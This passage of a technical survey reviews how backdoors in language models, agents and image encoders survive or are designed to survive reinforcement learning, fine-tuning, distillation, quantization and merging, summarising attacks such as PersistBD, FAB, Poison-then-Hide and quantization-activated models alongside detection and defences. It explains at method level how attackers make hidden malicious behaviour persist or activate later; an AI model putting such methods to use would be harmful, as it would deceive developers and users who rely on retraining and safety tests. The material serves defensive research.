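| 3 billion, ordinary | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion, PersistBD | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion, ordinary | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion, PersistBD | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion, ordinary | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion, PersistBD | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% | 36% |

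Reinforcement learning changed the ASR by at most two percentage points in all six cases. The changes were sometimes larger when the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the interaction. For the ordinary 30-billion-parameter backdoor, the ASR rose from 6% to 12%, which could be due to chance with 100 prompts. In the earlier experiments with partly overlapping data, it rose from 51% to 70% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of prompts alone can't explain a rise that large, but it may not recur in another training run. Zhan and colleagues did not determine the cause.

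The reward may not be the only reason for the stability, because reinforcement learning also used one-hundredth of the supervised learning rate and one-twentieth as many steps. With an Adam-type optimizer, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less, so reinforcement learning could move the weights only about 1/2,000 as far as supervised training could. It still helped the 7-billion-parameter agent, which solved 27 of 300 benchmark tasks afterward, up from 20. The 30-billion-parameter agent got slightly worse, so its results are weak evidence of what effective reinforcement learning would do.

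Other experiments suggest that the low learning rate isn't the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues ran GRPO at half the learning rate of their supervised stage, and the training greatly improved their agents' command-line skills. The ASR of their main backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model was 91.3% before GRPO and 92.7% after. Weaker backdoors lost a little, with one falling from 13.8% to 10.5%.

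Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned tool-using agent with GRPO on 200 tasks without triggers. Its success rate on normal tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while its attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. They explain that a reward based only on the outcome doesn't penalise a poisoned agent that can still complete the task. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the trigger never appeared in training, so the agent had no occasion to misbehave. They suggest that rewards for individual steps might penalise the malicious action, but that would also require the trigger to appear in training.

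### PersistBD, a backdoor refined before release

With PersistBD, the attacker starts with a model that already has a backdoor, trains one more low-rank correction, and merges it into the weights before release. The attacker trains the correction to strengthen the backdoor, to make clean training steps reinforce the backdoor instead of eroding it, and to keep the model's behaviour normal on clean inputs. They use their own clean tasks in this training.

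The refinement raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's ASR at the end of the pipeline from 20% to 76%. All three aims mattered. Without the strength aim, ASR after supervised training was only 5%, lower than with the ordinary backdoor, and without either of the other two aims it was 0%. In the experiments with overlapping data, PersistBD reached an ASR of 100% when combined with a trigger that another method, P-Trojan, had optimised.

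But strength and compatibility don't predict survival well across models. The refined 30-billion-parameter agent scored highest on both, yet its ASR after supervised training was half the 7-billion-parameter agent's. The developer's training may move the larger model further from the weights at which Zhan and colleagues measured these properties.

The attack on the 30-billion-parameter model would also be easy to notice, because planting the backdoor had already eliminated most of the agent's benchmark performance. A performance drop could not reveal the attack on the 7-billion-parameter model, because the clean version of that model solved none of the tasks.

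### Backdoors planted during pretraining

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining dataset and then ran all three post-training stages on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the model output a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. Their most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 outputs contained the command, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the share of individual outputs that contained it.

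| Model size | After supervised training | After DPO | After GRPO | Single outputs, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

DPO had little chance to remove the backdoor. It ran for about 220 steps at one-fortieth of the learning rate used in supervised fine-tuning, and its examples were about safety in conversation, not commands.

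The ASR rose with model size for both triggers they tested with this kind of poison. All the models saw the same number of tokens, so the larger ones did not receive more poison. For the file-path trigger, even the weakest 4-billion-parameter run (87.9%) had a higher ASR than the strongest 1.7-billion-parameter run (83.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. *Sleeper Agents* also found more persistence in larger models, but Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors showed no such trend. Their 30-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer family than the other two, so size wasn't the only difference.

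Planting a backdoor that survives post-training takes more poisoned data than planting one that works at the end of pretraining. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to make models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They did not post-train these models. When Hu and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, the final attack success rate was zero in all five of their runs. The two studies planted different behaviours, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap comes from post-training. But the number of documents needed to make a pretrained model produce gibberish may not be enough to compromise a finished agent.

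### Why do the two agent studies differ so much?

After all of the clean training, the attack success rate was 20% for Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model and about 92% for Hu and colleagues' backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model. Much of the gap comes from how the two studies scored attacks. Zhan and colleagues drew one output per prompt, and Hu and colleagues' figure is 50.9% on the closest equivalent measure.

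The choice of trigger explains much of the remaining difference. Zhan and colleagues' trigger is an unusual comment inserted into code. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string instead of a file path, the command appeared in only 1.8% of outputs, with one output sampled per prompt. The backdoor from pretraining therefore did worse than the one Zhan and colleagues planted later when both used inserted triggers and one output per prompt.

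The test prompts also favoured the file-path trigger. It was tested on setup requests, at least some of which already asked for a remote script, so downloading and running one was a natural response. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues excluded tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. Clean models never produced the attacker's command, so the poison must have caused it. But Hu and colleagues don't report how the poisoned models responded to setup requests with other file paths, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on the path and how much on the type of request.

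The form of the poison also mattered a great deal. The 92.7% result came from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as technical notes explaining that a certain path calls for a certain command. Example conversations demonstrating the behaviour, which are closer to Zhan and colleagues' training examples, reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned response pattern, whereas a stated rule becomes a belief that the model can apply in new situations.

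Alternatively, the demonstrations may never have transferred to the finished agent. They used various chat formats, none of which matched the agent's, and Hu and colleagues don't report testing the models in the original formats. The demonstrations also came in 20 writing styles and the stated rules in 50, so the greater variety may have helped the rules. A format mismatch doesn't always prevent transfer, since Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor also came from demonstrations in unfamiliar formats and survived almost completely.

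Timing is the hardest difference to judge. Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor by training a finished model for 1,000 steps on 2,345 pairs of triggered and clean examples. Hu and colleagues spread roughly 500,000 poisoned documents throughout pretraining. Poison added that early may become more deeply tied to the model's other knowledge, but Hu and colleagues also used far more of it. A researcher could separate these effects by using the same poisoned documents to plant the same trigger and command in one model during pretraining and in another afterwards, then giving both models the same post-training and scoring them the same way.

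## Can a backdoor be designed to survive later training?

Attackers can design backdoors to survive later training, but every published design depends on an assumption about what the user will do. In favourable tests, several designs kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 87% to 100% after clean training that removed much of an ordinary backdoor. When the user's data or settings differed from what the attacker prepared for, the ASR sometimes fell to a few percent.

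Attackers have tried to reduce the conflict between clean and backdoor gradients, to place the backdoor in layers that training barely changes, and to simulate the user's training before release.

### Reducing the conflict between gradients

RIPPLe, which Kurita and colleagues used in their film-review tests, adds a penalty to the attacker's loss whenever the clean and backdoor gradients have a negative inner product.

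The penalty helped less with other tasks. In a toxic-post detector, it raised the attack's success rate from 74% to 80% with one surrogate dataset and from 80% to 87% with another. A version that also changes the trigger words' embeddings raised it to nearly 100% in every setting. In spam detection, that version kept the classifier accurate, but its backdoor was weak.

RIPPLe is designed for only one small training step, so larger steps can defeat it. At the highest learning rate tested in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, a version of RIPPLe without the embedding change did only 2 to 6 points better on SST-2 than a plain backdoor.

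P-Trojan, the attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, adjusts the trigger instead of the weights. Before planting the backdoor, the attacker looks for a trigger that makes the backdoor's gradient point in nearly the same direction as the clean task's. In one comparison, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 for the chosen trigger and 0.20 for an ordinary one. After clean training on SST-2, the attack success rates were 100% and 70%, respectively.

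In three small language models, P-Trojan's attack success rate stayed at 99% to 100% after both stages of clean training, even though the second stage replayed some of the original reviews. Triggers tuned only to make the backdoor easier to learn did much worse.

Gradient alignment can't be the whole explanation. A cosine of 0.20 is positive, so under the first-order formula, clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor, but the backdoor lost 30 points. The study measures gradients at the outputs of the last layer, not at the weights, and chooses the trigger before poisoning changes the model. Either choice could explain the mismatch. Without a clean model's ASR, we also can't rule out that the chosen triggers partly work without a backdoor.

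Other attacks are also designed to reduce gradient conflict. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2023) do this in *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning* for models that users adapt with parameter-efficient methods. PersistBD and BadCLIP++ combine this goal with others.

### Placing the backdoor in early layers

Fine-tuning usually changes a language model's later layers most. An ordinary attack trains the model only through its final output, which puts most of the backdoor in those later layers. The layerwise attack instead trains every layer's output to respond to the trigger, so the early layers contain the backdoor too.

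The researchers checked this by reading predictions from each layer of BERT after clean fine-tuning. The early layers still responded strongly to the trigger. The backdoor had faded only in the top few layers. In a model poisoned with RIPPLe, the early layers hardly distinguished the trigger from another rare word.

This explains why the attack still worked on about half of triggered SST-2 reviews at a learning rate that nearly erased the older backdoors. It was much weaker on IMDb, whose reviews are about 20 times as long. When the attacker had used SST-2 as surrogate data, 15% of triggered IMDb reviews received the target label, against 9% for a clean model. Inserting ten triggers in each review raised the figure to 56%, but a reader would be more likely to notice them. For one pair of spam datasets, the rate with a single-word trigger was 2%.

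The design depends on users changing the early layers only slightly during later training. Some users give these layers a lower learning rate to protect general features, which would probably help the attacker. A higher rate for these layers might remove more of the backdoor, but the study doesn't test this.

### Simulating the user's training

RIPPLe approximates the user's fine-tuning with a single step. Other attackers run a short fine-tuning themselves, measure the target behaviour afterwards, and adjust the released weights to strengthen it. *PETA* does this for parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

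Simulation also lets an attacker build a model that behaves normally on release and misbehaves only after the user fine-tunes it. Researchers call this a fine-tuning-activated attack.

#### FAB

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAB, an attack that is activated by fine-tuning. Once the user has fine-tuned the model, it misbehaves on ordinary prompts, with no trigger in the input. The basic form of FAB is therefore not an inherited backdoor in the usual sense, though a variant also requires a keyword.

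FAB's loss has three parts. One rewards the target behaviour after simulated fine-tuning, and another keeps the released model close to a normal one. The third rewards the target behaviour after random changes to the weights, so that the behaviour depends less on exactly how the user trains the model. Random changes alone had almost no effect, but adding them to the simulated fine-tuning made the attack about 2.5 times as successful on average.

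The attack had its largest effect on safety training. On release, a backdoored 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 3% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on any one of four harmless datasets, it complied with 56% to 95%. Fine-tuning also weakened a clean model's safeguards, but that model complied with only 11% to 43%, so the attack added roughly 45 to 70 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

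Another version makes a model insert a brand name into its answers. The next table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model with this backdoor did so after different kinds of fine-tuning. Its rate before fine-tuning was 0.3%, and a clean model's rate was essentially zero throughout.

| User's training | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: all weights, 2,000 steps | 44% | 13% | 26% |
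| 10,000 steps | 31% | 11% | 8% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 19% | 1% | 14% |
| LoRA | 9% | 0.2% | 4% |
| One-fifth of the default learning rate | 5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Twice the default learning rate | 0.6% | 2% | 0.2% |

These results only partly support Gloaguen and colleagues' description of the attack as robust to the user's choices. The behaviour outlasted long training, but doubling the learning rate nearly eliminated it, and halving or doubling that rate is an ordinary choice. The attack also worked badly when the rate was too low. FAB probably activates best when training moves the weights about as far as the simulation did. This would explain why LoRA weakened FAB, even though LoRA usually preserves ordinary backdoors.

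The attacker needs to know little about the user's data. The attack worked better when the attacker simulated training on general instructions than on the dataset the user later chose. But it fails if the user's data directly teach the opposite behaviour. After training on general instructions with ordinary answers, the model inserted the brand name only 0.1% of the time.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists FAB's high compute requirements and the lack of tests on models above 3 billion parameters as weaknesses. Each step of the attack includes a whole simulated fine-tuning run, so the compute needed rises quickly with model size.

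#### Dormant Backdoor

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the adaptation process as a trigger. Activating the backdoor also requires a faint pattern in the image, which should have no effect until the user has fine-tuned the model. The attacker adjusts the pattern and the released weights together, using simulated fine-tuning on a public dataset.

They tested the attack on CLIP. When the attacker had only ImageNet data, the attack success rate (ASR) on five other image datasets was below 1% before the user's training and above 99% after LoRA. They also tested other training methods on one of these datasets, this time giving the attacker images from the same dataset but from different classes. The ASR was 96.5% after full fine-tuning and 94% after prompt tuning.

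In the same experiments, LoRA didn't always preserve an ordinary patch backdoor in CLIP. The backdoor's ASR fell to between 4% and 64% when the attacker had only ImageNet, but stayed between 69% and 99% when the attacker had other classes from the user's dataset.

The results for the dormant attack are striking, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Users had only 16 training images per class, so the tests say little about training on large datasets.
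- The paper gives no ASR for the optimised pattern on a clean model that has had the same training.
- The published loss keeps the released model close to a clean one only on images without the pattern. It has no term that directly stops the pattern from working before fine-tuning, so it is unclear why the initial ASR is so low.
- The target is the first class in each user's dataset. The paper doesn't explain how an attacker who knows nothing about the user's task would choose that class.

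#### Poison-then-Hide

Poison-then-Hide, Jin and colleagues' attack on image encoders, has three stages. The attacker first finds a faint trigger that works on several simulated fine-tuned models but not on the original. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the clean task and the backdoor together. Finally, the attacker trains the encoder further to suppress its response to the trigger before release.

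Jin and colleagues compared it with older attacks when the user trains all the layers. One older attack, Hibernated Backdoor, is designed to maximize the information shared by clean and backdoor gradients. The table gives average ASRs after fine-tuning, using ResNet-18 for house numbers and ResNet-50 for the other two tasks.

| Attack | Aerial scenes (RESISC, 45 classes) | House numbers (SVHN, 10 classes) | Tissue images (Camelyon17, 2 classes) |
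|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 87% | 54% | 98% |
| FAB, adapted to images | 22% | 52% | 97% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 12% | 54% | 97% |
| Latent | 2% | no result | 51% |

Poison-then-Hide has a large advantage on RESISC but almost none on the other two tasks. With CLIP encoders, it also leads on tissue images, at 73% against 60% for FAB. Latent's low results are unsurprising because it relies on the user freezing the early layers.

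The comparison may also underrate FAB, which Gloaguen and colleagues designed for language models. The image version already had an ASR of 97% on RESISC before fine-tuning, so it wasn't dormant. Its accuracy on the clean task was only 3%.

### Why learning the clean task helps

Jin and colleagues attribute much of their attack's success to the model learning the clean task along with the backdoor. During poisoning, the ASR passed 90% while clean accuracy was still about 20%, so a backdoor can look finished before the model has learned the clean task well. They saved copies of the model at different points and fine-tuned each one. Copies that had learned the clean task better generally kept a higher ASR, with a correlation of 0.54.

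Their explanation is that the backdoor and the clean task come to share features, so clean training can't easily change one without disturbing the other. Another possibility is that longer poisoning made the backdoor stronger. The copies had similar ASRs, but the experiment didn't measure their backdoor strength.

Learning the clean task before fine-tuning isn't enough to make a backdoor work afterwards. Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% clean accuracy on RESISC before fine-tuning, but its attack success rate stayed low after it. The trigger also matters, since fine-tuning erased most of the effect when Jin and colleagues replaced their optimised trigger with random noise, a regular wave pattern or the Latent trigger. Optimising the trigger on several simulated models worked more reliably than optimising it on only one.

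The hiding stage seems to matter less for survival. On house numbers, removing the term that suppresses the trigger lowered the final attack success rate only from 59% to 52%. The main purpose of the hiding stage is to make the released encoder look harmless.

Jin and colleagues also analyse when success on a simulated model should carry over to the user's model. Their bound on the distance between the two models' weights contains the factor (1 + ηL)^T, where η is the learning rate, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and T is the number of steps. If ηL is 0.01, this factor is about 2.7 after 100 steps but about 21,000 after 1,000. The theory therefore guarantees little about long training, and Jin and colleagues say it doesn't explain how fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor.

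In the single LoRA run on house numbers, the attack success rate was 55%, about the same as after full fine-tuning, although LoRA trained only 2.5% of the parameters.

### When these designs fail

Poison-then-Hide requires the attacker to predict what kind of task the user will choose and to pick a target class that exists in it. It failed when the user moved from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, even though both tasks have the same ten labels. P-Trojan depends on the user preserving the original task, and it weakened when the user didn't replay the old reviews.

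The user may also happen to have clean copies of the images the attacker poisoned, which can erase Poison-then-Hide. This is most likely when both use the same public dataset. An attacker with private images can avoid this overlap.

A large amount of other clean data doesn't have the same effect. When the user had about 200 times as many house-number images as the attacker, the attack success rate was still 55%.

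Two general detectors, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, found no backdoors in five ResNet-50 encoders that contained hidden ones. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five but didn't list the real target among its top suspects. MARTINI, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to resist it, left an attack success rate of 81.5% after further clean training.

CLIP-Inspector did much better on CLIP encoders backdoored with the same attack. It flagged all five backdoored models, and its repair cut the ASR to 2.15%, about chance level for 45 classes, while clean accuracy stayed at 95%. Jin and colleagues don't report how often this adapted version flags clean models, and it works only on CLIP.

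Dormant Backdoor evaded all seven defences that its designers tried. The designers attribute this to the defences looking for a backdoor that is already active. A user should therefore check for backdoors again after adapting the model.

For language models, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes a detection method that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the target behaviour. The method trains a benign reference model to match the suspect model, then searches for prompts on which their internal activations still differ. A dormant behaviour might produce little difference before adaptation, so this check too may work better on the adapted model.

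### Can users still rely on fine-tuning as a safeguard?

Fine-tuning can weaken or remove many backdoors, but users can't assume that it has removed one. Most evidence that it works comes from backdoors whose designers didn't prepare them for later training. If fine-tuning activates the attack, a user who deploys the released model unchanged may be safer than one who fine-tunes it. Safety tests on the released model therefore don't show whether the adapted model is safe.

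Some of these attacks are easy to test for after adaptation. FAB changes the model's answers to ordinary prompts, usually within a few hundred training steps, so a user can check early for harmful answers, unwanted advertising or unnecessary refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to the released weights, which can expose the behaviour without a full training run. Neither test would reliably reveal a backdoor that also needs an unknown trigger, because the model may behave normally on every prompt or image the user tries.

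Unusual training settings might help, since an attacker's simulations cover only some of the ways a user could train. FAB's success dropped sharply at twice the default learning rate, which supports this. But an attacker doesn't need to succeed against everyone who downloads a model, and users who keep the default settings would remain exposed. Super-fine-tuning avoids much of the accuracy loss that high learning rates cause, but it was not among the seven defences Jin and colleagues tested.

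## Does a backdoor pass through distillation, quantization and model merging?

An ordinary backdoor usually survives mild quantization, usually disappears in distillation on clean data, and weakens when a user merges the poisoned model with clean ones. Attackers have found ways to keep backdoors working through distillation and merging. Some backdoors start working only after the user has distilled or quantized the model.

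### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through those outputs. If none of the training inputs contains the trigger, the outputs include no examples of how the teacher responds to it.

In sequence distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher has written. In logit distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. A standard loss is

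(1 − α) CE + α τ² KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

CE is the usual loss on the correct answers, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities p_S are from the teacher's, p_T. The weight α balances the two. The temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities, so that unlikely answers count for more.

The probabilities of those unlikely answers can contain traces of a backdoor. Suppose the attacker's target is "truck", and a clean teacher gives a photograph of a dog a 1% chance of being a truck. A backdoored teacher gives it 3%, because the dog's fur slightly resembles the trigger. A student trained to match these probabilities learns that the texture counts a little towards "truck", which it could not learn from the answer "dog" alone. The full trigger may then raise the student's probability of "truck" much further.

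#### Language models

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared training students on their teachers' text with training them to match their teachers' probabilities, using the same 3,000 clean prompts. The teachers refused about 99% of triggered requests. Students trained on the text refused 1.3% of these requests on average, about the same as before distillation (2.2%). Students trained to match the probabilities refused 31% on average and as many as 85.5%.

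The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence, but no student reproduced it word for word, so an exact-match test would have given an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

Logit distillation doesn't always pass a backdoor on. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used it on six Llama 2 models with existing backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. Every student had an ASR below 6%. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with ASRs between 10% and 37%, but the sixth had an ASR of 93%, and its student's was 2%. The students' safety training may have made it harder for them to learn to comply with harmful requests, whereas Mansurov and colleagues' students only had to refuse, which they could already do.

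De Muri and colleagues argue that backdoors can fail to survive distillation because their triggers mostly consist of words that seldom appear in clean data. They built new triggers from several common words that rarely occur together. Each word alone slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities towards the target, so the student can learn the link without seeing the full trigger. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they added more examples containing at least one of these words to the distillation data.

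The table shows how often the students produced the target behaviour with and without the trigger.

| Teacher and student | Complies with harmful requests, with / without trigger | Answers in French, with / without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion to 3 billion parameters | 63% / 45% | 50% / 2% |
| Llama 2 to Llama 2, both 7 billion | 25% / 5% | 63% / 2% |
| Llama 2 to Mistral, both 7 billion | 21% / 21% | 69% / 3% |

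The French backdoor clearly passed to all three students. The attack success rate (ASR) overstates how well the backdoor for harmful requests transferred, because Mistral complied just as often without the trigger. Distillation had damaged Mistral's safety training without giving it a working backdoor.

An attacker may also get triggered prompts into the distillation data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in 5% of the prompts. As an unusual control, they also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers to the clean prompts and the attacker's refusal for the triggered ones. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts without a teacher and about 97% with one. Most of the apparent inheritance in these two families is therefore ordinary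 data poisoning. The smaller Qwen student did need its teacher, since it refused 95% of triggered prompts with one and only about 10% without.

Even the Qwen students did not copy their teachers' behaviour closely. The teachers refused after 99% of unfamiliar two-letter strings that were not the trigger, while the students refused after only 44%. A test that used only the real trigger would have missed this difference.

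#### Image backdoors built for distillation

Ordinary image backdoors also tend to disappear in distillation. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits Ge and colleagues' anti-distillation backdoor attack (2021) as the first designed to survive it. That attack trains a stand-in student alongside the teacher and adjusts the trigger and the teacher until the stand-in learns the backdoor. *INK* (2023) instead uses features that occur naturally in images as the trigger, so clean images can carry the signal.

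Chen and colleagues designed SCAR, a backdoor that stays inactive in the teacher but becomes active in the student. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's ASR was 1.5%, while students of three different designs reached 77% to 99.9% after distillation on clean images. On 50 classes of ImageNet, the students reached 53% to 92%. The detector Neural Cleanse did not identify the target class in any of three teachers.

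Much of these attacks' success may come from the trigger itself rather than the backdoor. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) rebuilt Ge and colleagues' attack, whose code was not public, and tested its trigger on clean CIFAR-10 students. The trigger made these students assign the target label to 85% to 97% of images from other classes. The rate was 90% to 97% for students of the backdoored teacher, so the backdoor added very little. On ImageNet, the trigger had almost no effect by itself, but planting the backdoor cut the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%. The original attack may behave differently.

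SCAR has a similar weakness. Its first step searches for a trigger that already fools a clean teacher and a clean student, and the attack failed completely when Chen and colleagues used a plain white patch instead. They list an ASR of 0% for clean models, but this can hardly refer to the optimised trigger. Wang and Zhao built a simplified SCAR and found that the students' ASR exceeded 50% only with triggers strong enough to fool a clean teacher most of the time. However, their version leaves out the simulated distillation, and removing that step in Chen and colleagues' tests lowered the students' ASR to between 5% and 84%. The trigger therefore probably doesn't account for all of the attack's success.

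Wang and Zhao's own attack gives better evidence that a real backdoor can pass through distillation. Its trigger fooled clean CIFAR-10 models only 3% to 5% of the time, but its ASR on students of the backdoored teacher was 61% to 99.9%. Even a plain white patch had an ASR of 75% to 91%.

Whether the backdoor passed to the students depended on the size of the training steps Wang and Zhao used to plant it in the teacher. With large steps, the teacher's ASR was 100% but the students' was about 4%. With much smaller steps, the students' ASR rose above 97%. They suggest that large steps keep the backdoor separate from the clean task, while small ones blend it into features that clean images also use, so that it leaves traces in the teacher's ordinary outputs. The teacher's clean accuracy was four points lower with the small steps, which fits this explanation.

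### Quantization

Quantization stores weights at lower precision. A common method divides the weights into blocks, finds the largest magnitude s in each block, and replaces each weight w in the block with s × a, where a is the permitted value closest to w/s. An 8-bit format has at most 256 permitted values and a 4-bit format only 16, so 4-bit rounding errors are much larger.

A strong backdoor should survive small errors. The toy classifier from earlier has weights of 2 and −6, which give a triggered margin of −4. If the permitted weights are 0.1 apart, rounding moves each weight by at most 0.05. The margin then stays between −4.1 and −3.9, so the attack still works.

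*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) tested both ordinary backdoors and backdoors designed to activate when the model is quantized. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor activated by rounding |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 96% / 96% / 88% | 29% / 31% / 96% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 98% / 98% / 35% | 11% / 99% / 100% |
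| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 98% / 99.5% / 94% | 9% / 97% / 99.9% |
| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 99.6% / 99.6% / 96% | 0.4% / 99% / 100% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 99% / 99% / 4% | 22% / 94% / 99% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 99% / 98% / 0% | 0.4% / 97% / 97% |

Rounding to 8 bits left every ordinary backdoor intact, while rounding to 4 bits gave mixed results. 4-bit rounding nearly removed the backdoor from ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, but clean accuracy fell from 56% to 45%. The backdoor's success rate fell to 0% in MobileNetV2, but this is weak evidence that rounding removes backdoors, because clean accuracy also fell from 40% to 2%.

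#### How rounding can switch a decision

A backdoor can stay inactive until the model is quantized. Suppose, for example, that quantization rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, and that a model gives triggered inputs the attacker's target label whenever a certain weight is above 0.48. The attacker first sets the weight to 0.50, then lowers it to 0.46 before release, so the released model labels triggered inputs correctly. When the user quantizes the model, the weight rounds back to 0.50 and the backdoor works again.

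In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to whole language models. They make a model misbehave, work out the range within which each weight rounds to the same value, and retrain the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. Quantizing the retrained model is then certain to give the malicious version, provided the user picks a rounding method the attacker prepared for.

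Their models need no trigger in the input. One code-writing model with 3 billion parameters produced secure code in 82.6% of tests at full precision, better than the original model's 70.5%. After 8-bit quantization, it did so in only 2.8%. A 2-billion-parameter model mentioned a particular brand in 0.1% of its answers before quantization and in up to 75% afterwards. A user who tested only the full-precision versions would have no reason to suspect either model.

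Wider ranges give the attack more room to adjust the weights. Each block's scale depends on its largest weight, so a few large weights widen the ranges for the other weights in that block. Phi-2 has more large weights than the smallest code model in the study, and its ranges were almost twice as wide. Quantization cut Phi-2's rate of secure code by up to 80 points, compared with 56 for the smaller model.

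*Mind the Gap* (2025) extends these attacks to GGUF, a family of formats that many people use to run language models on their own computers. Some GGUF formats set their scales to minimise rounding error, which makes the ranges harder to predict. The attack still worked on three models and nine GGUF data types.

#### Can noise or fine-tuning disarm it?

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization should push some of them out of their ranges. In Egashira and colleagues' test on Phi-2, this noise raised the quantized model's rate of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% without harming its benchmark scores. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to write code.

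Adding noise did not disable Hong and colleagues' ResNet18 backdoor, which still had an attack success rate of 98% at 8 bits. They had trained the backdoor to activate at several levels of precision, so it may not depend on the exact rounded weights. The noise was also about as large as the rounding errors, and larger noise might have worked.

Fine-tuning all the weights on a small set of clean images removed this backdoor, leaving an ASR of about 11% after quantization, close to chance for ten classes. Retraining only the last layer was much less effective. When Hong and colleagues adapted a backdoored Tiny ImageNet model to CIFAR-10 this way, the adapted model labelled 70% of triggered images "bird". The attacker had chosen a different class, but the trigger still controlled most of these predictions.

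The order of quantization and fine-tuning may also matter. To save memory, many users quantize a model first and then train a LoRA adapter on top. Any behaviour that rounding activates would already be active in the frozen weights, and the adapter would have to overcome it. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Egashira and colleagues report testing this order.

### Model merging

Merging combines several models that different people have fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. If θ₀ is the pretrained model's weights and Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made in model i, the merged weights are

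θ = θ₀ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

A simple average uses λ = 1/n. Other methods choose different coefficients, sometimes a separate one for each model or layer.

Suppose five models each have an ordinary-feature weight of 2. Four are clean, with a trigger weight of 0, and the fifth is poisoned, with a trigger weight of −6. Averaging them gives a trigger weight of −6/5 = −1.2 and a triggered margin of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is above zero, so the attack fails. With λ = 0.4 instead of 0.2, the trigger weight would be −2.4 and the margin −0.4, so the attack would succeed.

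*Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes merging as a cure for backdoors. A user who suspects that a language model has a backdoor merges it with other models from public sites, usually by taking a simple average of their weights. The other models can have backdoors too, as long as the triggers are different.

Averaging dilutes only the changes that differ between models. If the backdoor was already in the shared pretrained model, it is part of θ₀, which keeps its full weight. All five trigger weights would then be about −6, and so would their average. Merging is therefore a poor defence against a backdoor that every contributor inherited, unless their own fine-tuning has already weakened it.

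#### Attacks that defeat dilution

*BadMerging* (2024) shows that an attacker who contributes a single model can compromise the merged one without knowing how the user will combine the models. The attacker trains the backdoor to work across a wide range of merging coefficients, so that it still works when merging scales down the contribution of the attacker's model. According to the defence paper *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), BadMerging was the first attack designed for merging.

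*LoBAM* (2024) reports that earlier merging attacks became ineffective when the attacker was limited to LoRA. Its attack trains one malicious and one benign model with LoRA, then enlarges the difference between their weights. In the example, multiplying the poisoned model's trigger weight by 2.5 gives −15. Averaging reduces this to −3, so the triggered margin is −1 and the attack works again. The ordinary-feature weight is the same in both models, so enlarging the difference does not change it. In a real model, the enlarged difference could also affect clean inputs.

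### How these routes compare with fine-tuning

| Operation | What the new model takes from the released one | What weakens an ordinary backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all the weights, as a starting point | gradients from clean data |
| Quantization | all the weights, slightly altered | rounding errors, if they are large enough |
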